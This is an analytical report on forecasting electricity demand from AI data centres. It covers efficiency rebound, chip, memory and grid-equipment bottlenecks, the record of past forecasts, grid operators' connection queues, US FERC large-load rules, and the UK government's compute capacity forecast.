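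We can't infer the elasticity from the growth in 2025, because models also became more capable and new users arrived for reasons other than price. But the response is probably weak among users of free chatbots, who don't see the price fall and can read only so much text. Kauf (2026), in *Powering the Digital Economy*, a presentation for the IEA, points out that today's data centre electricity could generate more simple text than all the world's adults could read in a year. Making plain text replies more efficient should therefore save energy, unless the company uses the savings to run a larger model.

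Agents are different because nobody has to read most of what they produce. A company that pays for each token may give an agent ten times as much work when the price falls, or start using agents for jobs that were previously too expensive. In Kauf's comparison, a text query uses tenths of a watt-hour and an agent task uses tens of watt-hours. If a text query used 0.3 watt-hours and an agent task used 50, moving one task in twenty from text to agents would raise the average energy per task about ninefold. That would nearly cancel a year's tenfold efficiency gain, even if the number of tasks stayed the same.

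Developers also tend to use gains in training efficiency to build better models. On most estimates, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance was falling severalfold a year, yet the training compute of leading models kept growing. A developer would save compute only if it stopped at the old level of performance, and competition gives it little reason to do that.

Efficiency has little short-term effect on electricity use when chips are scarce. If every available chip is busy, a more efficient model lets the owner serve more customers or run more experiments, but the chips still draw about the same power. Electricity use would fall only if efficiency improved so much that owners ran out of profitable work for their chips.

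### What companies can build and finance

Forecast demand for compute can far exceed what companies can build. Actual use can't exceed either demand or capacity. When capacity is lower, customers face higher prices, waiting lists or usage limits. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of an hour of GPU time had risen about 30% that year, even though new chips deliver more computing per dollar. This increase is another sign that customers want more compute than suppliers have.

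High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, is one cause of the shortage. The IEA expects it to remain scarce until at least the end of 2027. A new memory factory takes about two years to start operating, and analysts estimate that current production can support about 25 GW of new AI servers a year. RAND, a US research organisation, projects that AI data centres could need 327 GW by 2030. The chips sold by the end of 2025 needed about 30 GW, and adding 25 GW a year for two years would bring the total to roughly 80 GW. To reach 327 GW, companies would then have to add more than 80 GW in each of the following three years.

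Power equipment can take longer to arrive than a data centre takes to build. Buyers typically wait two to three years for large transformers and may wait about five for gas turbines. In some places a grid connection takes five to ten years. Turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025. Manufacturers will eventually expand in response, but the queue is longer in the meantime.

The scarcest item determines how much companies can build, so errors in estimating these limits don't cancel out as they can when estimates are multiplied together. Suppose there is enough memory for 25 GW of new data centres, enough grid equipment for 20 GW and enough money for 30 GW. Companies can then build 20 GW. If grid equipment turns out to be plentiful, memory still limits them to 25 GW, but if any of the three falls below 20 GW, the total falls with it. A forecaster who uses the best guess for each limit will therefore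 tend to overestimate capacity.

Money could become the tightest limit. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects a further 75% rise in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the whole industry's capital spending is now almost 1% of the world's economic output. The largest cloud companies now put most of their operating profits into these investments and increasingly need outside investors, who may change their minds in much less time than it takes to build a power line.

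A change in investors' willingness to fund AI would greatly affect how fast compute grows. Capital spending has grown about 70% a year and chip performance per dollar 49% a year, so the amount of new compute has grown 2.5-fold a year. If spending growth fell to 20%, new compute would grow 1.8-fold a year, and in the third year companies would add only about a third as much as they would at the current pace. Spending also can't grow 70% a year for long, because four more years would take it from 1% of today's world output to more than 8%.

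Checks against physical and financial limits can also be wrong. In March 2025, Kamiya and Coroamă tested forecasts that AI would use 700 to 900 TWh in 2030. They calculated that every 100 TWh a year would require 11.4 million Nvidia B200 chips, costing over $340 billion. The forecasts therefore implied spending more than $2 trillion on chips alone. They judged this unrealistic and estimated that AI would likely use 200 to 400 TWh.

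Their calculation included the power used by the chips but not by the servers, networking and cooling around them. With Epoch AI's multiplier of 2.5 for this equipment, the same chips running at full power would use about 250 TWh a year, and the high forecasts would need only $1.0 to $1.2 trillion of chips. Investment has also risen so quickly that even $2 trillion by 2030 now looks possible. The cost of chips therefore doesn't rule out the high forecasts, though they may still be wrong.

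### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have overestimated the electricity needs of computing before. In 1999 a *Forbes* article by Huber and Mills, "Dig more coal -- the PCs are coming", projected that computers and the internet would use half of US electricity within a decade. Kamiya and Coroamă report that US data centres used almost 2% in 2008. Forecasters of that period had little evidence to work from. Two early estimates of the electricity needed to send a gigabyte over the internet, published seven years apart, differed by a factor of about 20,000. Improved equipment accounted for a factor of about ten, and differences in method, such as which equipment each study counted, accounted for the rest.

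A 2015 study by Andrae and Edler projected that data centres would use about 3,000 TWh of electricity in 2030 in its expected case and nearly 8,000 in its worst case. It multiplied forecast internet traffic by the energy used per unit of traffic. But a data centre's energy use depends mainly on how much computing its servers do, and a video stream can create heavy traffic with little computing. The study also left out how anyone would build or pay for the power plants. By 2020, Andrae had cut the expected figure for 2030 to 974 TWh.

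By then, *Nature* had repeated the original numbers in a news feature, and the Shift Project, a French think tank, had adapted the model to estimate the emissions from watching online video. The think tank also confused bytes with bits, an eightfold error, and overstated the climate impact about a hundredfold overall.

Global data centre electricity use rose by only about 6% between 2010 and 2018, from 194 to 205 TWh. Demand for computing grew strongly, but servers became more efficient and companies moved their work from small server rooms to large, well-run sites. From 2018 to 2023, electricity use grew by 50 to 80% because efficiency gains no longer kept up with demand. Analysts who expected use to stay flat, based on the 2010s, therefore underestimated it.

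Kamiya and Coroamă found that a study's method predicted its quality better than who had written it. They use the term "temporal proxy extrapolation" for projecting energy use from a broad indicator such as traffic. Studies that did this gave figures for 2023 from under 200 to about 2,000 TWh, with an average of 790 TWh, more than twice the likely total. Studies that counted servers and multiplied by their power use ranged from 210 to 500 TWh. Peer review did little to prevent weak estimates, since they rated five of nine peer-reviewed global estimates as low or low-medium quality. These ratings are their own judgements and partly reflect the method used, so the link between method and quality is partly a result of how they rated the studies.

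Forecasts based on good data can still be wrong, because new demand can appear later. In 2016 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory used detailed server data to project that US data centres would use about 73 TWh in 2020, almost no change from 2014. The laboratory later estimated 178 TWh for 2023. Consultancies have also had to raise their 2030 forecasts quickly. In January 2023 McKinsey projected 35 GW of US data centre capacity by then, and in September 2024, only 20 months later, it projected more than 80 GW. Kamiya and Coroamă advise against projecting more than five years ahead.

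To check some more recent forecasts, the table compares the IEA's estimate of 485 TWh for 2025 with projections by the Shift Project, Andrae, two Dutch researchers (Koot and Wijnhoven) and the investment bank Jefferies, all taken from Kamiya and Coroamă's review.

| Forecaster | Year published | Projection for 2025 (TWh) | Ratio to the IEA's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Shift Project | 2019 | 760–2,040 | 1.6–4.2 |
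| Andrae | 2020 | 204–412 | 0.4–0.8 |
| Koot and Wijnhoven | 2021 | 260–360 | 0.5–0.7 |
| The Shift Project | 2024 | 556–656 | 1.1–1.4 |
| Jefferies | 2024 | 766 | 1.6 |

The forecasts from 2020 and 2021, after a decade of nearly flat use, were too low, and those from 2024, during the AI boom, were too high. Jefferies's error came mainly from its starting point. It estimated that data centres used 524 TWh in 2023, about 1.5 times Kamiya and Coroamă's central figure of 340 TWh, and projected growth of 46% over two years. An increase from 340 TWh to the IEA's 485 TWh is growth of 43%, so the bank's growth forecast was almost correct, and better data on existing use would have removed most of its error.

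## Planning data centres and electricity grids

A developer can open a data centre two to three years after deciding to build it, but the power plants and lines that supply it usually take longer. A grid company that waited for a signed contract would often be years late, so it has to invest based on forecasts of demand.

If a new power line takes seven years and a data centre takes two and a half, the grid company has to start four and a half years before the developer. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025. Over those four and a half years, it would rise 6.2-fold if it kept growing at that rate, or 2.7-fold at 25% a year. The grid company has to decide how big a line to build before anyone knows which rate is closer.

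### What a wrong forecast costs

If the forecast is too low, data centres wait for grid connections, and existing customers may face higher prices or shortages. Waiting is expensive for developers. *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, IEA, 2026) puts the cost of an advanced AI data centre, including its computing equipment, at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, five to ten times the cost per kilowatt of a nuclear plant. At $45,000 per kilowatt, a 1 GW site costs $45 billion. Over an assumed life of five years, that is about $1 million an hour, whether or not the chips have power.

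Some developers avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating their own electricity from gas. A site with no grid connection needs spare equipment because it has to cope with breakdowns and sudden changes in load by itself. The IEA calculates that a reliable onsite plant needs 30 to 70% more capacity than the data centre's demand, so a 1 GW site would need 1.3 to 1.7 GW of generators. Turbines are scarce, so building an onsite plant may not be faster than waiting for the grid. According to the IEA, 15 to 27 GW of onsite gas generation may power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

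If the forecast is too high, the grid company has built lines and plants that nobody needs, and its other customers pay for them. The effect on their bills depends on how much the new equipment costs and whether the data centres arrive:

Average cost = (existing yearly costs + new yearly costs) ÷ (existing sales + new sales)

Suppose a region's electricity system costs $10 billion a year and delivers 100 TWh, or $100 per megawatt-hour. Data centres then apply for 10 TWh a year. If connecting them costs $0.5 billion a year, the average falls to $95, because they help to pay for equipment that already exists. If it costs $2 billion a year, the average rises to $109. If the electricity company spends the $2 billion and the data centres never open, existing customers pay $120.

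The IEA likewise finds that data centres can lower prices where there is spare supply and raise them where supply is already tight. Overbuilding also does less harm if someone else can use the equipment. The IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026) forecasts that US electricity use will rise by close to 2% in 2026, with data centres among the leading causes. In a growing system, other customers will probably need a surplus power plant eventually, but they are much less likely to need a substation built for a data centre that never opened.

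### The IEA's global forecast

The key input to the IEA's model is the industry's near-term projections of server shipments, which the agency assesses against likely demand and limits on supply. It then estimates how much electricity the servers and the buildings that house them will use. This works well for two or three years ahead, because manufacturers plan production and customers place orders in advance. Customers have not yet ordered servers for later years such as 2032, so estimates for those years depend much more on assumptions.

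For this reason the IEA's April 2025 study gave four cases. All start from an estimated 415 TWh in 2024.

| Case | Main assumption | Data centre electricity use in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | Faster AI adoption and fewer supply problems | Over 1,700 TWh |
| Base | Central assumptions about adoption and supply | About 1,200 TWh |
| High Efficiency | Same demand, but hardware and software improve faster | About 970 TWh |
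| Headwinds | Slower adoption and local bottlenecks | About 700 TWh |

(The Base figure is calculated from the IEA's statement that Lift-Off is about 45% higher.) The highest case is almost two and a half times the lowest. A power plant approved in 2026 may have only just started running by 2035, so its owner has to consider this whole range of outcomes.

The Base Case projected 945 TWh for 2030, and the IEA's April 2026 update raised this only to 950 TWh, about 3% of the world's electricity. Reaching that total from 485 TWh in 2025 would take average growth of 14% a year. Data centres' electricity use rose 17% in 2025, as the IEA had expected. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* compares this with growth of 3% in all electricity use. If growth stayed at 17%, data centres would use about 1,060 TWh in 2030.

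The projected slowdown is much sharper for AI. Electricity use in AI-focused data centres triples between 2025 and 2030, growing about 25% a year, half the 2025 rate. The IEA expects bottlenecks to slow growth over the next few years, but it also expects suppliers to invest in removing them, so demand after 2030 could be higher than it previously thought.

In its November 2026 World Energy Outlook, the IEA slightly raised its projection of data centres' electricity use in 2030, to roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The new figure comes from the Stated Policies Scenario, which follows the direction of governments' current policies, so it is not exactly the same kind of projection as April's. The increase of about 50 TWh is also small compared with the gaps between the four cases.

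In the November figures, AI accounts for about three-quarters of the growth in data centres' electricity use, and AI data centres will need 350 TWh more a year by 2030, which is more than Great Britain's total use, according to Skai.gr's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report on the new outlook. If that increase is the tripling projected in April, AI-focused data centres used about 175 TWh in 2025. If their use then grew by 50% a year, it would reach 1,330 TWh in 2030, more than the IEA now expects for all data centres. The 2030 forecast therefore depends heavily on whether the bottlenecks slow AI's growth as much as the IEA expects.

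Grid operators have to work out which towns will need the power, so a global total is of limited use to a grid company in Virginia or Ohio. In the Base Case, data centres account for less than a tenth of the growth in the world's electricity demand to 2030, but they cluster in a few places. The United States accounts for about 45% of the growth in data centres' electricity use, and China for a third.

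### How grid operators forecast local demand

Grid operators learn about new data centres mainly from connection requests, in which a developer asks for a certain number of megawatts at a certain place by a certain date. Adding up these requests gives far too high an estimate of future demand. A developer who wants one site may apply in four places and build wherever the connection comes soonest. Speculators with no customer and no chips apply because they may be able to sell their place in the queue. Even serious developers often ask for more power than they will need at first, as the IEA points out, and then fill the building with servers gradually.

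An operator can correct for each of these:

Expected load = distinct requests × share built × share of requested power used × share installed by the forecast year

The table applies this to 20 GW of requests, with two sets of assumptions that a forecaster might reasonably make.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Total requests | 20 GW | 20 GW |
| After removing duplicates | 10 GW | 15 GW |
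| After removing projects that nobody builds | 5 GW (50% built) | 10.5 GW (70% built) |
| Power used once the sites are full | 3.5 GW (70% of request) | 8.9 GW (85% of request) |
| Power used in the forecast year | 1.8 GW (half full) | 6.7 GW (three-quarters full) |

The two columns differ by a factor of almost four, though neither is close to 20 GW. The last step is particularly hard to judge because a late connection also delays the load. Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid* includes a warning from NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, that connection delays are complicating demand forecasts.

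Duplicate requests can make local forecasts wrong even when grid operators estimate probabilities perfectly. Suppose a developer applies for 500 MW in each of four regions but will build in only one. If each operator gives the request a 25% chance and adds 125 MW to its forecast, the national total is correct, but all four local forecasts are wrong because one region will get 500 MW of demand and the others will get none. If each operator treats the request as certain, one local forecast is correct, but the national total is 2,000 MW, four times the actual demand.

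There is good evidence that many requests will not lead to finished data centres. In the UK, 140 proposed data centres could together need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. In the United States, the IEA used satellite images to check data centre projects with onsite gas plants and found that only about a fifth had started clearing land or building. Some of the rest may be at an early stage, so the final completion rate could be well above a fifth.

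### Checking the requests against chip supply

Data centres in every region need chips from the same global supply, which limits how much of the regions' combined forecast demand can materialise. A single grid operator can't see this limit from its own forecast. If memory production stayed at its current level, which is enough for about 25 GW of new AI servers a year worldwide, manufacturers would supply 125 GW from 2026 through 2030, on top of the about 30 GW already sold. The proposed British data centres would take two years of the world's supply if they all held AI servers.

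The same check casts doubt on some American plans. Companies plan to build about 180 GW of new gas plants in the United States, roughly as much as the European Union's gas fleet, according to Skai.gr. Even if all these plants served data centres and had 70% more capacity than the data centres needed, the top of the IEA's range, they would supply 106 GW of demand. Filling those data centres would take 85% of the world's new AI servers for five years, but the United States accounts for only about 45% of the IEA's projected growth. Companies will therefore have to abandon or delay many of these plants, or sell the electricity to other customers.

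Some high forecasts are consistent with chip supply. McKinsey projected in 2024 that the United States would have more than 80 GW of data centre capacity by 2030. If 45% of the world's 155 GW of AI servers were there, they would need about 70 GW, and conventional servers could account for the rest. Memory makers are also likely to expand. If they doubled production from 2028, the five-year supply would rise from 125 GW to 200 GW. Comparing forecasts with chip supply is most useful for catching totals that are several times too high, such as an unfiltered sum of connection requests.

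### What training and inference change

Training can be done wherever there is power, so planners need to know how much of the growth in AI demand comes from it. McKinsey forecasts that AI demand will grow by 111 GW between 2025 and 2030, with training accounting for about 39 GW of that. In principle, governments and grid companies could therefore steer roughly a third of the growth towards places with spare capacity.

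Much inference has to run closer to its users, but the same country is often close enough. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a data centre 1,000 kilometres away adds around 10 milliseconds to a round trip. A planner who assumed that all inference had to be in or near big cities would put too much of it on the most crowded grids.

Local electricity demand is harder to forecast when a data centre could be built in many places. A developer planning a training site can compare offers from a dozen regions, so any one of its requests for a grid connection is quite likely to be a duplicate. A company that needs to serve hospitals in a particular country has fewer alternatives, so its requests are less likely to be duplicates. Grid operators could therefore forecast better if applicants had to say what a site was for, though many sites will both train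 models and serve users, and the owner may change the mix after the site opens.

Inference tends to peak when homes and offices need electricity, whereas a long pre-training run draws about the same average power day and night. Both cause sub-second swings in load, which can exceed 500 MW at a 1 GW site. Gas generators have difficulty following such fast changes, but batteries can absorb them. The IEA estimates that data centres could install 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030. A grid operator could also use these batteries during a power shortage, but only if their owners have a reason to offer them.

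### Ways to decide before demand is certain

Grid companies can make better decisions without a better forecast if developers bear more of the cost of being wrong. The simplest method is a deposit that the developer loses if it withdraws its request. At $50,000 per megawatt, for example, a 500 MW request would require a $25 million deposit, and applying in four regions would require $100 million. That would deter a speculator who has only an option on some land. It might not deter a large technology company, since $25 million is about a thousandth of the $22.5 billion that the finished site would cost.

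Minimum-payment tariffs deal with oversized requests by requiring the customer to pay for at least a fixed share of the power it requested, even if it uses less. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion to serve a 500 MW request, but the data centre only ever draws 200 MW. If the data centre pays in proportion to use, it covers $400 million, and two million households pay the other $600 million, or $300 each. With a minimum payment of 80%, the data centre covers $800 million and the households pay $100 each. Utility Dive reports that such large-load tariffs are spreading while US states take a more active role.

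A minimum payment is reliable only if the company that promised it can pay. Spencer and Singh found that the stock-market value of "neo-clouds", newer companies that rent out AI chips, rose by 110% between March and October 2025, then lost almost all of that gain by February 2026. If such a company failed in the fourth year of a fifteen-year contract, other customers would pay for the remaining eleven years. A utility can ask for a bank guarantee or a large payment at the start, but rich companies can provide these more easily than new ones.

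Flexible connections, also called non-firm connections, reduce what the grid company has to build. The data centre gets power sooner, and in return the grid operator may cut its supply when the grid is short of capacity. This is attractive because a grid needs its full capacity for only a small part of the year. If the 1 GW site loses power for 50 hours a year, the idle equipment costs the owner about $50 million, at about $1 million an hour. If accepting those cuts let the site open a year earlier, the owner would gain an extra year's use of equipment that costs about $9 billion a year.

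Training is well suited to non-firm service, under which the grid operator can cut a customer's power during shortages, because the developer can save the model's state and resume later. An inference operator can send requests to another region, provided that region isn't also short of power. In the central United States, the Southwest Power Pool already has federal approval to offer non-firm service to large customers. However, a customer may agree to cuts in advance but resist them when they come, so the grid operator needs the technical means to enforce them.

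Grid companies can also build in stages. Suppose a $1 billion line takes seven years, and the first four, spent on planning, land and permits, cost $50 million. The company can spend that $50 million early on each of several possible lines and commit the rest only when developers have signed contracts. It then needs three years' notice, about as long as a data centre takes to build, instead of seven. The approach fails for a line that needs scarce transformers, unless the company also orders those early and can use them elsewhere.

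All of these tools work better when operators know what developers are actually doing. The IEA wants technology companies to disclose more and to work with grid operators on demand projections. The US Department of Energy (DOE) made a narrower request about PJM, the country's largest grid operator, which covers all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) reports the DOE's argument that continuously tracking delayed, reduced and cancelled projects would help to charge the costs of new generation to the customers responsible. Operators could also find duplicate requests from developers if they shared such records with each other.

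### US federal rules on large loads

The federal rules for connecting data centres are still being developed. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, took up the subject after the DOE asked it in October 2025 to consider reforms. That December, FERC found PJM's rules for co-located load unclear and inconsistent. FERC (2026) defines co-located load as a customer connected on a power plant's side of the plant's link to the grid. FERC ordered PJM to offer several kinds of transmission service, including for customers that can limit how much they draw from the grid (Certrec, *FERC Directs Nation’s Largest Grid Operator to Create New Rules*).

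On 18 June 2026 FERC widened this to all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction. It told them to show that their rules for how large loads connect and pay for network upgrades and transmission are just and reasonable. A large load is one with a peak above 50 MW, according to the law firm White & Case. The training cluster with 20,000 H100s in the earlier example would need 35 MW, so it would not count as a large load, but the service with 94,000 H100s would, because it would need at least 164 MW.

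The orders set no single national tariff. *FERC directs grid operators to reform procedures for large loads* (Willkie, 2026), another law firm's analysis, explains that FERC gave guidance on what it expects and left each operator to write its own terms, a method that has limited litigation in the past. *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026) quotes FERC's David LaCerte as saying that the agency would dictate the solutions if operators failed to act. The orders did less than the Trump administration had wanted, according to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026).

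Such terms are hard to write, as PJM's experience shows. PJM had proposed that data centres either bring their own new generating capacity or accept an interim service under which PJM could cut their power. This would have protected existing customers if supply fell short of PJM's forecast. On 9 October 2026 FERC rejected most of the plan, saying that the curtailment rules intruded on the states' jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). A flexible connection can therefore be technically sound and still fail because the wrong authority imposed it.

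The operators filed new proposals on 16 November. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM now wants to study requests from large customers and power plants together in a single one-year review. This would let PJM see whether the new plants in an area can supply the new data centres there, which it can't easily do when it studies them separately. Other operators' filings focused on customers that bring their own capacity, flexible loads, and clearer information about costs. Until FERC decides which of these terms to accept, developers choosing sites can't be sure which will apply.

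### Are the forecasts inflated?

Critics of the forecasts make a strong case that connection requests overstate future demand. Developers have good reasons to request more power than they need, and at more sites than they will use. There are not enough chips to fill all the proposed sites, and investors may lose patience. Past forecasts of computing's electricity use have also often been far too high.

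This case is much weaker against the IEA's central projection, which does not come from adding up requests. Growth in 2025 matched the IEA's projected rate, and its satellite tracking shows that the capacity of the largest AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months. Servers and finished buildings are better evidence of growth than a pipeline of announcements, which can be mostly speculative. Companies are paying for this growth, with planned capital spending of $715 billion in 2026.

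Known projects could account for most of the growth that the IEA expects, so the projection doesn't depend on thousands of speculative projects being built. An extra 350 TWh a year for AI is an average of 40 GW, or about 50 GW of capacity if sites run at 80% of their maximum. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the IEA has counted 93 large AI data centres with a projected capacity of about 50 GW. The match is less exact than it looks, because some of that capacity is probably running already and some will be late.

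Chip supply would allow AI to use more electricity than the IEA forecasts. With 155 GW of AI servers in place by 2030 and a load factor of 80%, AI would use nearly 1,100 TWh a year, about twice the 525 TWh that the IEA's figures imply. In effect, the IEA assumes that grid connections, power equipment and finance will limit AI to about half the capacity that memory supply would allow. That is plausible, given how long the queues are. But faster connections would make the forecast too low, so a government that speeds them up should not treat 1,000 TWh as a ceiling.

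To estimate demand over the next two or three years, a local grid operator can count data centres under construction and contracts backed by financial commitments, and give little weight to other requests in the connection queue. Beyond that, it has no reliable list of projects, so the order of spending matters more than the forecast. The operator does best to secure permits, land and reusable equipment first, and to build dedicated lines only after a customer has agreed to pay for them.

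## Planning national computing capacity

Grid operators plan for data centres that developers have proposed. A national government also has to judge whether developers will build enough in the country, and how much computing capacity to buy itself. The UK government published its evidence on both questions in July 2025 in DSIT's *Compute Evidence Annex*, which accompanied the *UK Compute Roadmap*. The annex's forecasts come from a model that DSIT commissioned from McKinsey. DSIT calls them preliminary and says they are not an agreed government forecast, though it used them to set a target for public investment.

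### How the model estimates demand

McKinsey estimated each kind of demand separately and added up the results. For business inference, it started with the value that AI could create in each industry. It used adoption rates and the compute that typical uses need to estimate what firms would spend on generative AI, then converted the spending into power:

Business inference (GW) = yearly AI spending (£ billion) ÷ yearly operating cost per watt (£)

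For consumers, it forecast how often people would use a chatbot:

Consumer inference = people online × interactions per person per day × compute per interaction

Training started from the known costs of developers such as OpenAI, which McKinsey projected forward at past growth rates:

Training (GW) = current yearly cost (£ billion) × (yearly growth factor)^years ÷ yearly operating cost per watt (£)

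McKinsey estimated the public sector's computing demand in much the same way as that of business. It based its estimates for other AI work on forecasts of Nvidia's chip shipments, and those for conventional computing on shipments of ordinary processors. For the years after 2030, it mostly extended the estimates in line with global trends.

Small differences in annual growth rates compound into large differences over several years. McKinsey's analysis allowed compute per token to rise by up to 1.3-fold a year, which would raise it 4.8-fold over six years. DSIT cites growth in training costs of 2.6-fold a year since 2016, while Epoch AI's figure since 2020 is 3.5-fold a year. From the same starting cost, Epoch AI's rate would give a cost six times as high as DSIT's after six years.

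The conversion from spending to power is also unreliable. DSIT puts the operating cost in London at £9.50 per watt, so £1 billion of spending would pay for 105 MW. But customers' payments also cover the AI company's other costs and its profit. Anthropic spent about 60% of its 2025 revenue on serving customers, so converting all of that revenue into power would overstate the compute by about two-thirds.

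DSIT misapplied the cost per watt when it estimated that training GPT-4 in the UK would have cost about £9.5 billion. That estimate adds £32 million for the training to the yearly cost of running a 1 GW data centre. Elsewhere in the annex, DSIT says that training GPT-4 took 10 to 100 MW. At £9.50 per watt, a full year at that power would cost £95 million to £950 million.

### What the model projects

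| UK demand, GW of IT load | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, all computing | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2030, all computing | 5.1 | 6.3 | 8.5 |
| 2035, all computing | 7.4 | 9.6 | 13.6 |
| 2035, AI only | 5.0 | 7.2 | 11.2 |

The 1.8 GW covers all data centre computing, although DSIT's summary calls it "AI compute demand". AI made up about a third of it, or 0.6 GW. Conventional computing reaches 2.4 GW in 2035 in every scenario, so the whole difference between the scenarios comes from AI.

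Inference rises from 16% of UK compute demand in 2023 to between 57 and 71% in 2035. If the low scenario has the lowest share and the high scenario has the highest, inference will need 4.2 to 9.7 GW, about 85% of all AI computing in the country. That share is well above the 60% that McKinsey forecasts worldwide for 2030, presumably because few companies train their largest models in Britain.

In the medium scenario, demand grows 23% a year until 2030 and 9% a year after that. McKinsey extrapolated the later years from global trends, so the slowdown is weak evidence about UK demand.

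### Where the 5 GW gap comes from

DSIT's most prominent finding is that the UK could be 5 GW short of computing capacity by 2030. This assumes high demand, at 8.5 GW, and the 3.3 GW of supply that McKinsey expected from announced projects and investment trends without government intervention. McKinsey thought medium demand was more likely, which would leave a gap of 3 GW, or 2.7 GW for AI alone.

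The supply figure is also conservative. DSIT also published a medium supply scenario, in which the UK has 5.3 GW in 2030. In this scenario, grid connection delays are resolved, but electricity remains expensive and planning complicated.

| Demand in 2030 | Gap with 3.3 GW of supply | Gap with 5.3 GW of supply |
|---|---|---|
| Low (5.1 GW) | 1.8 GW | None (0.2 GW spare) |
| Medium (6.3 GW) | 3.0 GW | 1.0 GW |
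| High (8.5 GW) | 5.2 GW | 3.2 GW |

By 2035, the outcome could range from a shortfall of 8.2 GW to a surplus of 3.6 GW. The 5 GW figure is therefore a bad case that planners should prepare for, but a poor basis for deciding how much to build.

These gap estimates all exclude any large growth in frontier training, the training of the most advanced models. A single 1 GW training site would raise the expected gap from 3 GW to 4 GW. Excluding this growth is reasonable when estimating what the country needs, since developers can train elsewhere. But DSIT also warns that a shortage would weaken Britain's ambition to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker", and the estimates do not measure the capacity that ambition would require.

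A recent count supports the model's short-term supply forecast. Alexander (2026), in *Inside the reality of Britain’s data centre boom*, found 154 data centres with a combined IT load of just over 2.1 GW, matching the medium supply scenario for 2026. Established operators planned another 5.3 GW, mostly by 2030. The UK would reach 3.3 GW if they finished only 22% of it on time, but meeting medium demand would require 79%.

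The medium forecast puts demand at 2.9 GW in 2026, so the UK should already be 0.8 GW short. However, Alexander found that much of the existing capacity is unused, and figures from the House of Commons Library also suggest this. *Data centres: planning policy, sustainability, and resilience* (2026) puts data centres' share of UK electricity at about 2.5%. The country uses roughly 300 TWh a year, so data centres draw 0.9 GW on average, less than half their capacity. A forecast gap in capacity therefore does not show that customers are going without, although operators need some of the spare capacity for busy periods and breakdowns, and older buildings may not be able to cool AI chips.

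### Testing the other figures

The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) equates 1 GW with about a million high-end GPUs, which allows 1,000 watts per chip and nothing for servers or networking. In practice, 1 GW can power about 480,000 GB200s, though these match the computing power of 1.2 million H100s. The error doesn't affect the capacity gap, which is measured in gigawatts, but a purchasing plan based on DSIT's figure would include more than twice as many GB200s as the available power could run.

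DSIT has revised the annex once, in April 2026, changing the environmental material but not the demand and supply figures. The original put emissions from AI computing at no more than 0.142 million tonnes of CO₂ by 2035. Carbon Brief's *CO2 from UK data centres could be ‘hundreds of times’ higher* pointed out that this would require almost completely carbon-free electricity. Running 11.2 GW of AI computing for a full year would use 98 TWh, which would cause 4.9 million tonnes of emissions at the government's target of 50 grams per kilowatt-hour. The estimate is now 34 to 123 million tonnes over ten years, according to the list of changes in DSIT's *Compute Evidence Annex* (2026).

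The corrected version still seems to overstate water use by a factor of a thousand. It projects that AI computing in the UK will consume 0.1 to 0.5 trillion cubic metres a year by 2035. If data centres used about 2 litres per kilowatt-hour, 98 TWh would take 0.2 trillion litres, so DSIT probably meant litres. Neither mistake changes the gigawatt figures, but both suggest that nobody checked the model's outputs against simple physical limits before publication.

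A newer government-commissioned study estimates far higher demand. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that the consultancy Technopolis puts current UK demand at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year and expects it to reach 1.1 trillion by 2031. Meeting current demand would take about 4 million H100s running all year, which would draw roughly 6 GW, three times the capacity of all Britain's data centres. Meeting the 2031 demand would take about 126 million H100s. Even with chips as efficient as the GB200, it would require over 100 GW, more than twice the country's peak electricity demand, compared with 7.2 GW in McKinsey's medium scenario.

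Some of this computing could be abroad, but the study's figures also conflict. Technopolis estimates that national facilities meet around 15% of the UK's advanced compute demand, which would be at least 5 billion H100-hours a year. Isambard-AI, the largest of them, has 5,448 chips of the H100's generation and could supply at most 48 million. The 15% may be a share of users rather than chip-hours, or the total may be far too high. Technopolis and London Economics' *UK High-Performance Computing for AI* acknowledges that users of national facilities were probably overrepresented in the survey that Technopolis partly relied on. Until someone reconciles these numbers, the McKinsey forecast is safer to plan with.

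### From the forecast to targets

The forecast's clearest effect was on the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of public supercomputers that began with Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. The government promised to expand it twentyfold by 2030 and, according to the national research funding agency UKRI, set aside £1 billion.

DSIT derived the twentyfold target from public sector demand, which could reach 0.2 GW by 2030. Isambard-AI and Dawn provide less than 0.01 GW. But most of the projected demand comes from running AI in healthcare, whereas AIRR serves public researchers, universities and smaller companies, according to OECD's *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026). Hospitals need a service that is available at all hours, while a research supercomputer runs jobs from a queue. The calculation shows that the public sector will need much more compute, but not that researchers need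 20 times as much.

The budget is enough only if computing keeps getting cheaper. Twenty times Isambard-AI is about 109,000 H100-equivalents. At the IEA's cost of about $45,000 per kilowatt for an advanced AI data centre, building that capacity with GB200s would cost around £3 billion. If costs per unit of compute fell as fast as chip prices have, the same capacity would cost about £0.9 billion after three years, so the government has a reason to buy late, though researchers would have to wait. The trade association techUK (2025) warned that many existing public systems would reach the end of their service lives within 18 months, so some of the new capacity will replace old machines.

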